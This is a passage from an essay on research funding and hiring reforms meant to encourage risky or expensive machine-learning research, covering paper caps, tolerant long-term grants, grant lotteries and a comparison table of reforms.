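Funders have gone further by limiting how many papers they consider. In 2010 the German Research Foundation restricted the number of papers that grant applicants could list, allowing at most five in the CV. Britain's national research assessment, which helps decide how much core funding each university gets, also considers only a sample of researchers' work. In 2021, universities submitted an average of 2.5 pieces of work per full-time researcher for a seven-year period, so a British department gains little in the assessment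 from a lecturer's twentieth paper. Some universities gamed earlier rounds by recruiting well-published researchers shortly before the deadline.

If hiring committees judged candidates only by their best paper, the odds would change for the hypothetical student with 24 months left. Suppose the student is one of ten candidates for a job, and the other nine have only small papers. Trying the ambitious project, which has a 20% chance of success, would give the student a 20% chance of getting the job, compared with 10% for writing small papers like everyone else. With only four candidates, small papers would be the better choice, with a 25% chance.

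This calculation assumes that the committee recognises the important paper. Busy members might judge it by its conference or citation count instead of reading it, and candidates could choose a famous paper to which they had contributed little. The student would still have an 80% chance of finishing with no paper, and companies that count papers could continue to do so.

### Grants that tolerate failure

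The best evidence that funding rules affect risk-taking comes from biology. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared two ways of funding American life science. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private foundation, supported researchers for five years at a time, let them change direction, and was fairly lenient at the first renewal. It gave researchers it dropped time to wind down their work. The National Institutes of Health mostly funded specific projects for three to five years and was much less forgiving if they failed.

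The economists compared 73 scientists whom HHMI had appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the HHMI group, then measured how each group's output changed after the appointments.

HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than expected from the comparison group, and 96% more papers among the most cited 1%. They also published about 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. The increase in both successes and failures suggests that they were taking bigger risks, and their papers also moved into newer topics.

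HHMI gave its scientists more money and prestige as well as more time, so the study can't show which of these mattered. HHMI may also have chosen people who were about to do exceptional work. The scientists were all already successful, so the result is a weak guide to what an average machine-learning professor would do with the same freedom.

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked American academics how hypothetical grants would affect their plans. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks but had no such effect on those without tenure, and the effects were small overall. A doctoral student has even less security. If a professor's grant allows failure but the student still needs three papers, the professor could take a risk that mostly harms the student if it fails. To prevent this, the grant could guarantee the student another year of pay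 if the project fails.

A professor could also game a long grant by promising bold work and then continuing with safe projects. HHMI dealt with this by judging what people had achieved over the whole period before renewing their support.

### Drawing grants at random

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder draws winners at random from the rest. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used one since 2013 to award its Explorer Grants, which fund unusual ideas with large potential benefits. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (2020) reports a survey of applicants in which 63% accepted random selection for these grants, but only 40% accepted it for other kinds. The British Gateway awards of computing time already use random selection when there are too many good applications.

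A lottery helps a strange idea if reviewers agree that it is sound but disagree about its importance. Reviewers can still reject it at the first stage. Researchers can improve their chances by submitting more proposals. If each has a 20% chance, two give a 36% chance of winning at least once, so a funder needs to limit how many proposals each person can submit. The survey measured whether applicants found the method acceptable, not whether it leads to better discoveries.

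### Which reforms reach expensive ideas

Most of these changes would help with risk or volume without paying for any GPUs.

| Reform | Helps risky ideas? | Helps expensive ideas? | Reduces the number of papers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept & Feasibility type | Yes, if they are very original | Lets a group publish a small first test | No |
| Negative Results type | Only if the failure is surprising | No | No |
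| Refutation and replication tracks | Little | No | No |
| Registered reports | Yes | Yes, once someone pays | Probably not |
| TMLR and journal tracks | Makes failures easier to publish | No | No |
| Retrospective conference | Little | No | Only if it replaces other meetings |
| Reviewer credits | Perhaps, through better reviews | No | Slightly |
| Submission caps | No | No | Perhaps |
| Hiring on a few papers | Yes, if competition is strong | Only indirectly | Probably |
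| Long, tolerant grants | Yes | Yes, if they are large enough | No |
| Grant lotteries | Yes, if reviewers let them through | Only if the awards are large | No |

A funder could combine an award of computing time with a registered report. For the reading-order experiment, reviewers would first approve the models, settings and comparisons, and the funder would then release GPU-hours in stages. The group would still get a publication if the advantage disappeared early and the funder did not pay for the largest models.
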